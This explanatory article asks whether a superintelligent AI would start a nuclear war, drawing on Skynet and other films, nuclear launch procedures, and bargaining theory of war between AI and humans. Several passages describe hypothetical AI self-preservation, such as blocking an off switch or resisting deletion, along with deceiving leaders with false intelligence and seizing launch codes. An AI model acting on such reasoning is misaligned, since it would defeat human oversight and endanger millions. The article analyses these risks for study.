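# Would a superintelligent AI start a war or manipulate humans into one? Nuclear conflict and the Skynet comparison

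## What does the question mean, and how could a nuclear war begin?

Skynet is the fictional defence computer that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films, a series James Cameron began in 1984. The Skynet comparison describes the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) by reference to that machine. People who argue about the dangers of AI often use it, some because they fear something similar and some because they find the fear silly. The underlying question is whether a machine far more intelligent than any human would attack people with nuclear weapons, trick them into using those weapons on each other, or do neither.

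The films spend very little time on how their war begins. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2029, explains it in a short speech. Cyberdyne Systems built a network of defence computers for the American strategic forces, and the military trusted it "to run it all". The network became intelligent, saw everyone as a threat, including the people on its own side, and decided on extermination "in a microsecond". The opening title, reproduced in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*, adds that the machines' war on the survivors went on for decades after the "nuclear fire".

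*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains Skynet's motive and method. Congress funds Skynet after Cyberdyne's computers have flown American stealth bombers without crews or mistakes. The system goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. In the dialogue on IMDb's *Terminator 2* page, it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August, and its operators panic and "try to pull the plug". Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia, starting a war that kills three billion people. John Connor asks why it attacks Russia, since the Russians are supposed to be friends by now, and the Terminator tells him that "the Russian counterattack will eliminate its enemies over here".

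Skynet's plan therefore has two parts. First, it attacks directly by firing the American missiles without a human order. Second, it relies on the Russians to see the missiles coming and retaliate, which kills the people trying to switch Skynet off. The missiles are real, so nobody has to lie to the Russians about them, but the Russians presumably mistake who launched them. A machine would need control of the weapons to carry out the first part, and the ability to predict or shape a frightened government's response to carry out the second.

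### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and persuasion. Nobody has shown that one exists, so claims about how it would behave are inferences from reasoning about goals, experiments on weaker systems, and knowledge of governments and weapons. The term describes only ability, so two equally capable superintelligences could do entirely different things.

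What a superintelligent AI would do depends on its goals. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The misalignment can be minor. For example, a chatbot trained on the approval of human raters may learn to flatter them when it should correct them. The extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes. Takeover is distinct from nuclear war, because an AI might gain control without violence, and a nuclear war might leave neither humans nor AI systems in control of much.

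In the films, the AI becomes hostile when it becomes self-aware. AI researchers worry about a danger that requires neither hostility nor self-awareness. Suppose an electricity company gives a very capable AI the job of preventing power cuts, and the AI chooses its actions by estimating how many power cuts each one leads to. It expects 10 over the coming year if it keeps running and 50 if the operators switch it off. If there is a one in twenty chance that they will switch it off, blocking the switch prevents, on average, one twentieth of 40 power cuts, which is two. An AI that considers only power cuts will block the switch whenever it expects doing so to cause fewer than two. It would do this without hatred or fear of death, because it expects more power cuts if it is switched off.

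The AI would have a similar reason to seek resources. More computing power, money, spare transformers and influence over the engineers' decisions would all help it reduce the number of power cuts. Such resources would also help an AI whose job was to prove theorems or sell shoes. This tendency for very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, is called instrumental convergence.

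The argument assumes that the system chooses actions by their long-run outcomes, and that its goal leaves out its operators' wish to be able to switch it off. If designers could reliably build that wish in, the conclusion would change, but whether they can is one of the main unsolved problems in the field. The argument also doesn't show that an AI would start a nuclear war. An AI that wanted to stay in operation might quietly copy itself to another data centre, which is much easier than starting a war and wouldn't destroy the power stations it needs.

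### How a state decides to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect attacks and order nuclear strikes. The American system has perhaps 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a launch through that system from the first alarm to the turn of the last launch key.

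The first warning of a launch comes from infrared satellites, which detect the exhaust plume of a large missile almost as soon as the engine lights, anywhere on Earth. The data go through ground stations to three command centres: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Five radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can then detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it took off.

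The delay matters because the satellites and radars check each other. The American assessment system uses "dual phenomenology", meaning two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, so a fault that causes an error in an infrared sensor shouldn't cause the same error in a radar. Meanwhile, the warning teams give their commanders a first estimate of how confident they are, and more senior people join a conference call until somebody brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip the intermediate ranks. Their confidence also depends on intelligence beyond the sensor data, and the president is more likely to get the call if the country is already in a crisis with an adversary. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that "there is almost no such thing as absolute certainty" in early warning.

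Then the president decides. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief him on a set of prepared strike options, which a military aide carries everywhere in a briefcase known as the football. The president may pick one or ask for something else, though planners can improvise only small strikes in the time available. He may also wait to see whether anything lands. The law doesn't require him to consult anyone, and he can overrule all his advisers.

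If the president orders a strike, he proves his identity with a code on a plastic card. The Pentagon centre turns his choice into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Sending it could take one minute. The crews compare the message with codes from their own safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share each squadron of 50 missiles, and a crew "votes" for launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. Land-based missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile once it has launched.

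The crews can check that an order is authentic, but they have no way of knowing whether the warning that led to it was true.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives the usual figure for the whole decision window, 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response. The experts Knight-Boyle cites allow less than ten, but they count only the president's share, from when he is alerted until a reply might no longer be possible. With so little time, a president might act on the satellite warning alone, before the radar has reported.

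Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The United States keeps this option but does not commit itself to using it. The argument for it is that missile silos are in known places, where an enemy could destroy them, and an enemy gains less by striking first if he expects the reply to be launched before his own missiles arrive. The argument against it is that the sensor report may be wrong and a launch can't be undone. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think the policy "could force the president into a dangerous corner", where he must use the land-based missiles or lose them. Submarines at sea make the case for launching quickly much weaker, because they can survive a first strike and fire afterwards.

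States differ in who may order a launch. In the United States only the president can, and his advisers must then "transmit and implement" the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Knight-Boyle adds that officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and that if the president called out of the blue, with no attack under way, they would have time to ask him why. In China the authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. In Britain the prime minister decides, and leaves sealed letters of instruction aboard the missile submarines in case no government survives. India and Pakistan assign the decision, at least on paper, to councils. Anyone trying to cause a launch by deceit would have fewer people to convince where one person decides, though that person's advisers may be suspicious.

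### Three routes to war

An AI could enter this sequence at several points. Asking who intends the war and who gives the order to fire helps distinguish the possibilities.

| Route | Who intends the war | Who gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | The AI | The AI |
| Deliberate manipulation | The AI | A human leader whom the AI has deceived or persuaded |
| Unintended war | No AI, and possibly no human either | A human leader acting on an error, in haste or out of fear |

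Skynet's first strike is the familiar example of direct attack. In a less cinematic version, an AI would steal the authentication codes and send the missile crews a launch order that passes every check. The AI would have fooled the officers who turn the keys, but this would still count as a direct attack because no leader had decided to launch.

In a case of deliberate manipulation, two nuclear states in a border crisis might both rely on the same AI to summarise their intelligence. The AI falsely reports to each government that the other is preparing to fire. One president has doubts but only eight minutes to resolve them, and he orders a strike himself. The launch procedure works as designed. Strategists already had a term, catalytic war, for a war between two powers that a third party deliberately provokes, but they had another state in mind as the third party. If the third party is an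 AI, that changes who might have the motive, and possibly how good the forgery would be, but governments faced the basic problem long before AI.

In the third route, neither a person nor an AI sets out to start a war. An example comes from the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, which presents a study by researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. One country builds an AI that combines drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts to work out where its rival keeps its weapons. The AI does what its owners want, but the rival now fears that a first strike could destroy its missiles and leave it unable to hit back, so it prepares to shoot early. Edward Geist, one of the RAND researchers, speaks of "itchier trigger fingers". This could happen even if the system doesn't work, as long as the rival believes that it does. If there is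 then a false alarm, like the one a Soviet satellite system produced in 1983, a human leader may order a nuclear strike.

A commentary in AI Frontiers attributes nearly all the danger to this last route. It argues that leaders will never let a machine decide whether to launch, and that the main danger comes from arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave less time to think. That may be right about the systems governments are buying now. The argument applies less clearly to a superintelligence, which might not wait to be given control and whose persuasive abilities nobody has been able to test.

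The routes also differ in what they require of the AI. Unintended war requires neither superintelligence nor misalignment, since ordinary software can contribute to one. A misaligned AI trying to attack directly would need access to the weapons or the communications that control them. An AI that used manipulation wouldn't need that access, but it would need to influence what a leader sees and believes, and be skilled enough to get past other people's checks.

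Some cases fit more than one category. A government might order a perfectly obedient AI to deceive a rival's leaders. If that led to war, the intention would have been human even if the AI did all the lying. This is misuse of an AI, which solving misalignment wouldn't prevent. Skynet also fits more than one category, because it intends the whole war and orders the first launch but relies on Moscow to order the second. A rule that kept machines away from American launch codes would have stopped Skynet's plan at the first step, but it wouldn't stop the president in the border crisis, who holds the codes himself, from acting on a false report.

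## How have films about machine-started war affected public opinion and policy?

Filmmakers had been pairing computers with doomsday weapons for 27 years before *The Terminator* introduced Skynet. Some of those fictional computers did not want a nuclear war.

According to AI Frontiers, *The Invisible Boy* (1957) was arguably the first film to combine AI and nuclear weapons. In the film, a supercomputer takes control of Robby the Robot and schemes to dominate the world with an armed satellite. The satellite is most useful to the computer as a threat, so the plot is closer to AI takeover than to any of the three routes to war.

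*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about nuclear blackmail. The United States hands its missiles to a computer, Colossus, so that no frightened human can start a war by mistake. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, and the two demand to be connected. When the governments cut the connection, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and one gets through before the leaders give in. Engineers later try to disarm the warheads in secret, and Colossus punishes them by blowing up two missiles in their silos. By the end, it offers to abolish war and famine in return for obedience. Colossus keeps its direct attacks small because the threat of firing its other missiles is enough to get what it wants.

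In *WarGames* (1983), nobody wants a war. After an Air Force officer refuses to turn his launch key during a drill he believes is real, the military gives the job to a computer. David Lightman, a teenager looking for unreleased video games, connects to the computer by telephone and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) describes how screens at the warning centre then show Soviet missiles, launched from submarines offshore, five minutes from impact. Up to this point the film is about unintended war. But the computer then tries to crack the launch code to finish the game, which would be a direct attack by a machine without ill will.

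Skynet's start is less abrupt in *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) than in the first two films. A virus is spreading through civilian and military networks, and a general activates Skynet to destroy it. The virus turns out to be Skynet. It has gained access to the weapons by deception, but the war is still a direct attack, since the general thought he was only authorising the removal of a virus.

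The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) is an AI known as the Entity, which can falsify almost anything on a digital network. It shows the crew of a Russian submarine an enemy vessel that isn't there. They fire a torpedo at it, and the torpedo comes back and sinks them. This scene is the closest these films come to deliberate manipulation, although the victims are one crew and not a government. In the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity prepares a direct attack by seizing the nuclear arsenals of one state after another. Fear of the Entity brings the American president close to starting the war first, by striking the other nuclear powers before it controls every missile.

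### Reagan and *WarGames*

*WarGames* is the best documented case of such a film getting a government's attention. According to Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, which draws on interviews and papers in the Reagan Library, President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, he met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He asked whether anyone had seen the film, then described the plot at length while some of the lawmakers tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

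Memos and studies followed. On 17 September 1984, 15 months after the question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*.

Kaplan understands Reagan to have been asking whether somebody could break into the military's most sensitive computers, and the directive was a response to that question. The surviving drafts cover committees, technical standards and the powers of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, but not who, or what, may order a nuclear launch. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film's writers, credits the film with a larger effect in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*. He believes that both superpowers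 took systems offline after the film and put more humans in the loop, meaning that a person must decide whether to use a weapon. The drafts contain no evidence for the second change.

Kaplan's version is such a good story that it is worth checking against the documents, which show that officials were working on computer security before Reagan saw the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1967 that computers would become much easier to break into once people could access them from outside the building. *Computer Security Within NSA* (Faurer, 1983), a memo by the agency's director, dates the founding of the Defense Department's Computer Security Center to just over two years earlier, about 1981.

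The directive began as a revision of a 1977 presidential directive on protecting telecommunications, according to a CIA official's cover sheet of 7 September 1983 for an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group for this, which first met on 29 August, and the NSA supplied a draft. The official warned his superiors that adding computers considerably changed the policy's scope and that the NSA's larger role was controversial. He didn't mention Reagan's question or the film.

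It is unclear whether Reagan's question to Vessey prompted the policy revision. The group met less than three months after he asked it, and its major change was to add computers to a policy about telecommunications. Both facts fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the NSA had wanted responsibility for computers all along and used a routine revision to get it. A later White House draft directs officials to begin with computers connected to telecommunications systems, which is the weakness Lightman exploits, but a policy that grew out of telecommunications would probably have started there anyway.

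The film's plot and the officials' concerns also had a common source. While writing the screenplay, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes doubted that anyone could really dial into NORAD's computer, so they asked Ware, who had helped design software for it. According to Kaplan, Ware told them that some officers liked to work from home at weekends and left a port open, so anyone who dialled the right number could get in. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and later became the main author of the directive, was an old friend of Ware's and had worked at the NSA. He knew that the agency was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that others could do the same to the United States.

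So an expert's warning reached a president through the film, and the president then raised it with the expert's friend. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer whom MEL Magazine interviewed, points out that the Defense Department had ignored Ware for years and that a Hollywood film got its attention more effectively. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, calls this the WarGames effect. Scientists help make a frightening film partly because they hope it will bring money or political support to a problem they already care about.

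It seems most likely that *WarGames* put the subject on the president's agenda and may have sped up the bureaucracy, while the contents of the policy came from people who had long held their views. Latham's text gave the NSA responsibility for protecting computers across government and business, but Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman concerned about civil liberties, got a law passed that overrode it.

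Bankston says that congressional committees also watched clips of *WarGames*, presented to them as realistic, at hearings on what became the first federal laws against hacking. These laws came before the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American statute on the subject. Lawmakers also had real break-ins to consider. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), which followed hearings in September and October 1983, refers to hackers who had broken into the computers of large companies and government agencies. The film may have drawn interest to the hearings, but it didn't determine the subcommittee's conclusions, which were that the press worried too much about such outsiders and that the greatest threat came from employees with permission to use the machines.

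The best witness to whether the film affected Reagan's views on nuclear weapons is Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched it with him at Camp David. He remembers a silence when the film ended, which Nancy Reagan broke by asking if it could really happen. In The Washington Times (2018), Weinberg wrote that of the hundreds of films he watched with Reagan, this was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking, and that it strengthened an opposition to nuclear weapons that Reagan already had. Speaking to MEL Magazine, he flatly denied that films had influenced Reagan's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear disarmament. The two statements can both be true if the film affected Reagan's thinking but not his policies. However, Weinberg was a loyal aide and had some reason to resist the idea that a former actor based his foreign policy on films.

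### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, President Joe Biden watched the film *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required the leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Some accounts give the film part of the credit for the order.

The only evidence that the film influenced Biden's AI order is a remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched it with the president. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't been concerned about AI beforehand, "he saw plenty more to worry about" (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*). Reed was joking about a man who was already worried, and he did not say that the film led to the order or to anything in it.

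The rest of the report describes several other influences on Biden. His science advisers and his cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI. Aides had shown him fake pictures of himself and his dog. He had heard software copy a person's voice from three seconds of recording, and he worried about older Americans getting calls from scammers who sounded like relatives. Boak and O'Brien connect these fakes to the order's section on labelling AI-generated material, but they don't connect the film to any specific part of the order.

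The timing also weakens the case that the film influenced Biden. *Dead Reckoning* reached American cinemas in July 2023, but in June he had already told a meeting of AI campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

Other outlets made the claim more dramatic as they repeated it. Two days after the Associated Press report, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order, while quoting the same remark from Reed. The entertainment site Looper claimed that the film had terrified the president. Neither outlet had a new witness. In Reagan's case, people can check the chain of events. He asked a general a question, the general found the answer, and officials wrote papers. Nobody has described a similar step between Biden's film night and his order, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

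A commentary in AI Frontiers portrays researchers and policymakers as fixated on the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons, and attributes press interest in the subject to a story that audiences know from films. As signs of this fixation, it cites scores of research projects, discussions at the United Nations and at summits between the United States and China, and money from funders as varied as the US Department of Energy, the MacArthur Foundation and the AI company Anthropic.

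All this shows that many institutions take the subject seriously, but not that films are the reason. A funder who had never heard of Skynet might still worry about using unreliable software with nuclear weapons, since warning computers have produced false alarms before. The claim about newspapers is easier to believe, because editors choosing a headline or picture know which film readers will think of.

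### What experiments show about public opinion

Reagan and Biden were unusual viewers. To find out whether films change public opinion, researchers need to compare people who differ only in their exposure to the films, which is difficult in a country where almost everyone knows what a Terminator is.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a survey experiment to test whether science fiction films affect opinion on banning autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2018. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to scare people. Both sides assumed that the films affect opinion, but hardly anyone had tested it.

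Young and Carpenter describe their survey on the political science site Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether people became more hostile to the weapons when the survey called them "killer robots".

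Neither the name nor the reminder of the films made a significant difference across the whole sample. The only clear effect was that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but they found it only among the most committed fans, who are a small part of the population. When people were asked to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral objections or practical doubts about the weapons.

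They conclude that Americans dislike killer robots because of what the weapons would do, and that the films have little measurable influence on most people. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more caution because the experiment was limited in what it could detect.

Young and Carpenter reminded people of films rather than showing them one, and the people who got the reminder late had lived with the same films for decades. References to *The Terminator* appear in news photographs, jokes and memes, and reach people who have never watched it. If those references had made the whole country more fearful in the 1980s and 1990s, both halves of the sample would be equally fearful, and the experiment would find no difference between them. The experiment tested whether a reminder changes opinion now, which is the right test of the accusation that campaigners frighten the public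 with their vocabulary. It could not measure how Americans' opinions would differ if James Cameron had made a different film.

The sample size is also a limitation. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so a reminder that moved opinion by three points could easily go unnoticed. The finding about fans depends on far fewer people. If one respondent in ten counted as a committed fan, each half would have about 50 fans, and chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 points. It would be good to see this result repeated before relying on it.

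Because people weren't randomly assigned to watch a lot of science fiction, the link between watching it and opposing the weapons could run either way, or a third factor such as age or general interest in technology could explain it. The researchers did control the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction of fans who got the film questions first is better evidence of cause, though only of the effect of a reminder on people who already knew the films well.

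Later surveys have found that science fiction viewing is correlated with attitudes toward AI more generally, as it is with attitudes toward robots and gene editing. Like the first half of the result for fans, these correlations don't establish that viewing shaped the attitudes, because people choose what they watch.

There is better evidence that the name makes little difference to public support. In an earlier survey, Carpenter asked people whether they supported the campaign for a ban, calling it either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Support was about the same either way. She did find that the phrase "killer robots" seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign, so it may help campaigners get press coverage without changing readers' opinions.

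In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts Carpenter's finding that Americans broadly oppose autonomous weapons in principle, but reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. Telling people why their country might need a weapon seems to affect them more than calling it a killer robot does. This suggests that the public isn't simply reacting to films, because people strongly influenced by *The Terminator* ought to be harder to persuade.

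Surveys of fear or distrust can't show on their own whether films shaped public opinion. AI Frontiers cites a figure of only 3% for Americans who would trust information from AI "almost all of the time". That may well mean that a politician who proposed letting an AI make nuclear decisions would be in trouble, but people can distrust AI simply because a chatbot gave them a wrong answer. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity could be thinking of Skynet, an engineered disease or a war that starts by accident, and unless the pollster asks which, these answers are counted together. Even a respondent who picks nuclear war from a list may have got the idea from a film, a newspaper or a scientist.

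An average across 1,000 people would also miss the kind of influence *WarGames* had in 1983. That influence depended on one viewer, President Reagan, who could order a general to find out whether a break-in like the one in the film was possible.

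## Would a superintelligent AI have reason to fight humans at all?

In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off. That explains why the two sides are at odds, but most disputes never lead to a fight. Two farmers who both claim a field usually settle, because both would lose something in a fight and the field would be no bigger afterward. An AI might have good reason to resist its operators, like the AI that blocks its off switch to prevent power cuts, and still do better by making a deal than by going to war.

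Political scientists have studied the same puzzle in wars between countries. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both governments know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, so both should prefer a settlement that avoids them. His example is two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, they can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them, which is $50 on average minus the $20. Many possible splits would give each of them more than $30, and both would be better off with any of these than with fighting.

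### The bargaining model

Suppose an AI and humanity want the same resources, such as electricity, land and computing power, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*; otherwise humans do. Fighting also makes the AI lose *a* and humans lose *h*, as fractions of the total. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to humans. The AI prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*. Humans prefer peace if they keep more than 1 − *p* − *h*, so the AI's share must be below *p* + *h*. Any peaceful split that gives the AI a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h* is therefore better for both sides than war.

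If *p* is 0.6 and both costs are 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to the AI and 0.3 to humans. Both sides would prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. If they settle on 0.6, humans keep 0.4 and each side gets 0.1 more than it would on average from a war, so the AI has reason to settle even if it doesn't care about people.

The model assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share of equal expected value. Fearon thinks this is plausible for national leaders, who normally want to keep their territory and power. The assumption is less reliable for an AI. An AI that valued only the complete achievement of its goal would prefer a 60% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed 60% share.

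The model also assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are arguing about. Even a dispute over switching off an AI may allow a compromise. Although an AI is either running or it isn't, the operators could offer to switch it off for repairs and run it again afterwards. The AI's problem would then be whether to believe them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that in war generally, when a dispute seems to be over something indivisible, the real obstacle is that the parties can't commit to a deal.

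### When one side is getting stronger

Suppose humans expect *p* to rise from 0.6 to 0.95 as the AI improves. War would then be worth 0.85 to the AI, so it would reject any smaller share. A deal would leave humans at most 0.15, while a war today is worth 0.3 to them. If most of what they care about lies in the future, they do better to attack now, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

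Even a generous offer from the AI might not stop humans from fighting. Suppose the period before the shift in power accounts for a tenth of everything at stake, and the AI lets humans have all of it. They get 0.1 from that period and at most 15% of the remaining 0.9, for a total of 0.235, which is still less than the 0.3 they expect from war. A permanent 60–40 split would be better than war for both sides, but the AI can't credibly promise to keep to it. Once it is stronger, it will want to renegotiate, and no court or police force could stop it.

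Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his analysis, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. German leaders had this worry about Russia in 1914. Russia could have promised to leave Austria-Hungary alone in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there, so the promise would have been worthless. One solution is for the rising side to give up some of its new strength. For an AI, that might mean letting humans limit its computing power, provided they could check that it had no more hidden elsewhere.

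The advantage of a surprise attack can also rule out a deal, even if neither side is growing stronger. If the AI would win with probability 0.75 by striking first and 0.45 if humans struck first, and the costs are still 0.1, the AI will attack unless it gets at least 0.65. Humans will attack unless the AI gets 0.55 or less, so no share satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often starts wars by itself, because countries live in peace for years with the same weapons that supposedly make a first strike irresistible. He thinks it mostly makes other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept.

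### Goldstein's argument that war is likely

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AI and argues that the obstacles that prevent bargains between humans would be especially common between humans and AI. He considers AI of broadly human ability that can reason strategically and has goals that conflict with humanity's. It might be one system, many copies of one system, or a group of different systems that pool their money and protect each other. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, so war in his account does not require hatred or a blunder. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that writers on AI risk were neglecting the similar possibility that an AI might see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them.

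An AI and humans might fight because they disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance of victory at 0.8, humans put it at 0.5, and each side expects war to destroy 0.1 of the value in dispute for it, the AI will demand at least a 0.7 share and humans will concede at most 0.6. No deal is possible when the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Goldstein gives many reasons why those chances would be hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and the fighting might take place largely on computer networks. Engineers can't read a system's plans from its internal workings, and its behaviour in testing may not carry over to a new situation.

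Two sides can agree on the odds of an outcome that is hard to predict, as people do with a coin toss. Goldstein recognises this and adds reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, both sides may bluff, and people may be overconfident. A leader who thinks of AI as a mere tool won't see it as a party to negotiate with.

The point about different conclusions is hard to reconcile with the assumption that everyone is rational. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so he attributes disagreement to secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese knew how good their army had become,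 but they couldn't prove it to the Russians without revealing how they planned to fight. An AI that had found a flaw in a military network would be in a similar position, because humans would fix the flaw if the AI demonstrated it to strengthen its bargaining position.

**Shifts in power.** AI performance has improved predictably as developers have used more data and computing power, and companies can profit from continuing. Goldstein adds that some abilities have appeared suddenly as models have grown, and that AI systems may increasingly improve their successors. Sudden jumps worry him most because two sides may not have time to adjust a bargain as they could if the change were gradual.

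Some of the obvious compromises would shift power between humans and the AI. Letting the AI improve itself a little would strengthen its position in the next negotiation, while accepting an off switch would weaken it. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded a few small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war.

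This is the most persuasive part of Goldstein's argument. It works even if both sides agree on who would win, and it relies on a trend that anyone can observe. But it assumes that humans notice the trend and act together on it, and a public that can't agree on whether AI is dangerous may do neither.

The last of Goldstein's main causes is a lack of limits on how bad a war would get once it started. He describes a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by showing restraint if it expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that human enemies form such expectations around conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a border, or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.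 These lines work best if they mean something to both sides. Goldstein fears that an AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and that its data centres may stand inside human cities.

Fearon doubts that coordination problems of this kind give two countries a reason to start a war. If both sides prefer peace and only need to know that the other does too, they can talk. An AI and a government could also talk, and could agree on explicit limits where traditional ones were missing. Goldstein suggests something like this, borrowing from the physicist Leo Szilard a published price list that matches each human city to a cluster of AI computers. The harder problem is whether either side would believe the other, which is again a problem of commitment.

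Goldstein's paper gives good reasons to think that the usual protections against war would be weaker between humans and AI. It doesn't estimate how likely war is, and the bargaining model can't provide an estimate. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly chance. Countries often keep secrets and gain or lose power without going to war.

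### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

If neither humans nor an AI can make promises the other believes, one remedy is to give the AI access to the institutions people use to make believable promises. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harms done to them. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. The proposal doesn't depend on AI being conscious, because its purpose is to protect people.

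They begin with present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%, so the company has a strong reason to delete or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, which gives it a reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. The company also gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone.

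Salib and Goldstein reject simpler remedies. Threatening to punish a badly behaved AI won't deter it if it already expects deletion. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect an AI's right not to be shut down as AI became more powerful, and the right would take from the AI's owners whatever it gave the AI. A peace treaty would fail for a similar reason, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

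Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from each deal, and each deal is small enough for a court to enforce. For example, humans might give an AI computing time to use for its own goals in exchange for a cancer treatment. Over many years, the expected gains from trade could be worth more to the AI than what it could seize in a war. The AI would also have property to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter it.

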